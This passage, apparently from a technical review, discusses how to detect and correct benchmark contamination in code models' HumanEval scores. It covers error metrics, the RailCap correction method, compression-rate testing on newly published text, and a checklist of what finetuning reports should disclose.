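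$$G = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\Delta(q)\right|, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\left|\Delta(q)\right|$$

If a method leaves half of the questions 20 points too high and pushes the other half 20 points too low, G is zero but A is 20 points.

Something like this happened with LNE-blocking, a method that suppresses an answer more strongly when the model's certainty suggests a leak. Its average score was about 2 points from the clean model's, but its average error per question was 18.8 points. Questions that were still too easy contributed 10.4 of this, and questions that had become too hard contributed 8.4.

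A is also easy to exploit when the clean model is weak. A correction that made the model fail every question had an average error of 21.9 points, which was lower than the errors of two of the four real methods. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by the clean model's chance of success and gave each group equal weight. On this measure, the error was 32.6 points with no correction, 29.3 with LNE-blocking and 19.1 with their own method, RailCap.

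RailCap first records the model's answer under greedy decoding. As the model samples new answers, RailCap checks for any run of four tokens that matches the recorded answer. When it finds one, it lowers the next recorded token's score to that of the second-ranked token, which makes the model more likely to depart from the memorised answer.

Even someone who needs only the average has no reason to expect the errors to cancel out for another model or another kind of leak. When the leaked questions were reworded copies, LNE-blocking did worse by the grouped measure than no correction on all three models in the study.

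Code scores would probably be harder to correct. A short function may have one obvious solution, and RailCap would push the model away from it whether or not the problem had leaked. Like the leak detector CDD, the correction could also treat the repetitiveness that comes with long finetuning as evidence of a leak. The result for LLaMA-3.1-8B couldn't be checked either, because there is no version known never to have seen HumanEval.

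### Measuring prediction on new text

Another option is to give up fixed problems and test how well a model predicts text published after its training. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models this way, using 7,000 samples collected in July 2026 across 14 categories, including Python and other code.

They measure the compression rate, based on the fact that a model can encode text in fewer bits if it gives that text a higher probability:

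$$\text{CR} = 100 \times \frac{-\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{8 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

The rate is the total loss in bits divided by the size of the original text in bits, and a lower rate is better. Dividing by text size makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens, which perplexity per token doesn't allow.

LLaMA-3.1-8B has a compression rate of 5.08% on new Python code. Its initial perplexity on HumanEval's solutions is 1.66, or 0.73 bits per token, which is a compression rate of about 3% if those tokens average three bytes. By this rough estimate, the model predicts the solutions more easily than new code, as it would if they had leaked into its training data. But whole files of new code contain comments and unusual names, and HumanEval's prompts describe what comes next, so the gap could easily arise without a leak.

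New text makes direct leaks less likely, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a recent date doesn't guarantee a clean test. A new file can also contain old code. For finetuned models, the greater drawback is that the compression rate is another form of loss. Ruan and colleagues' model solved more problems as its loss on HumanEval's solutions rose, so this kind of measure could give a lower rank to a model that solves more problems.

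Base models can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Qwen3.5-9B compresses new Python better than Falcon-H1-7B (4.51% against 5.12%), but in *Think Twice* it scores ten points lower on HumanEval+. Qwen3.5-9B did much better in the other team's test, so the choice of prompts may explain this.

### What a finetuning report should disclose

Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check what developers and researchers disclose about their test results. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 13% fully described the test settings and number of attempts, and none addressed all five types of leak. The readers often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

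For a claim that finetuning improved a model's HumanEval score, the following would remove most of the competing explanations:

- The finetuning data, a search for problems that match HumanEval in meaning as well as wording, and the score after training without the matches. If the gain survives, leaked problems in that data can't explain all of it.
- The prompts, sampling settings and scoring software for both the base model and the finetuned one. If they are the same, a change in the test didn't produce the gain.
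- The score of every checkpoint and the rule for choosing one. If the developers fixed the rule in advance and didn't use HumanEval to choose, the score is not a lucky pick.
- A list of the problems that each model solved. With it, readers can run the paired test and judge whether chance could explain the difference.
- Perplexity on the reference solutions at every checkpoint. A large rise makes repeated training on exact copies of those solutions unlikely, but doesn't exclude reworded problems with different solutions.
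- Accuracy before and after finetuning on rewritten problems that need different code, and on new problems. If the model improves on these as well, it has learned more than a set of HumanEval answers.
- Results from several training runs with different random seeds. If they agree, the gain doesn't depend on one fortunate run.

A team finetuning someone else's model often can't check what was in the pretraining data. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an entry, with a reason. Someone finetuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on CodeFeedback could report a search of CodeFeedback and write "unknown" for Meta's pretraining data.

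The evaluator already has the list of solved problems, and measuring perplexity takes one pass over 164 short solutions. Repeating the training and testing on rewritten problems take more work. They matter most when someone claims that one training method is better than another, since a difference of a few problems may then decide which method other developers adopt.
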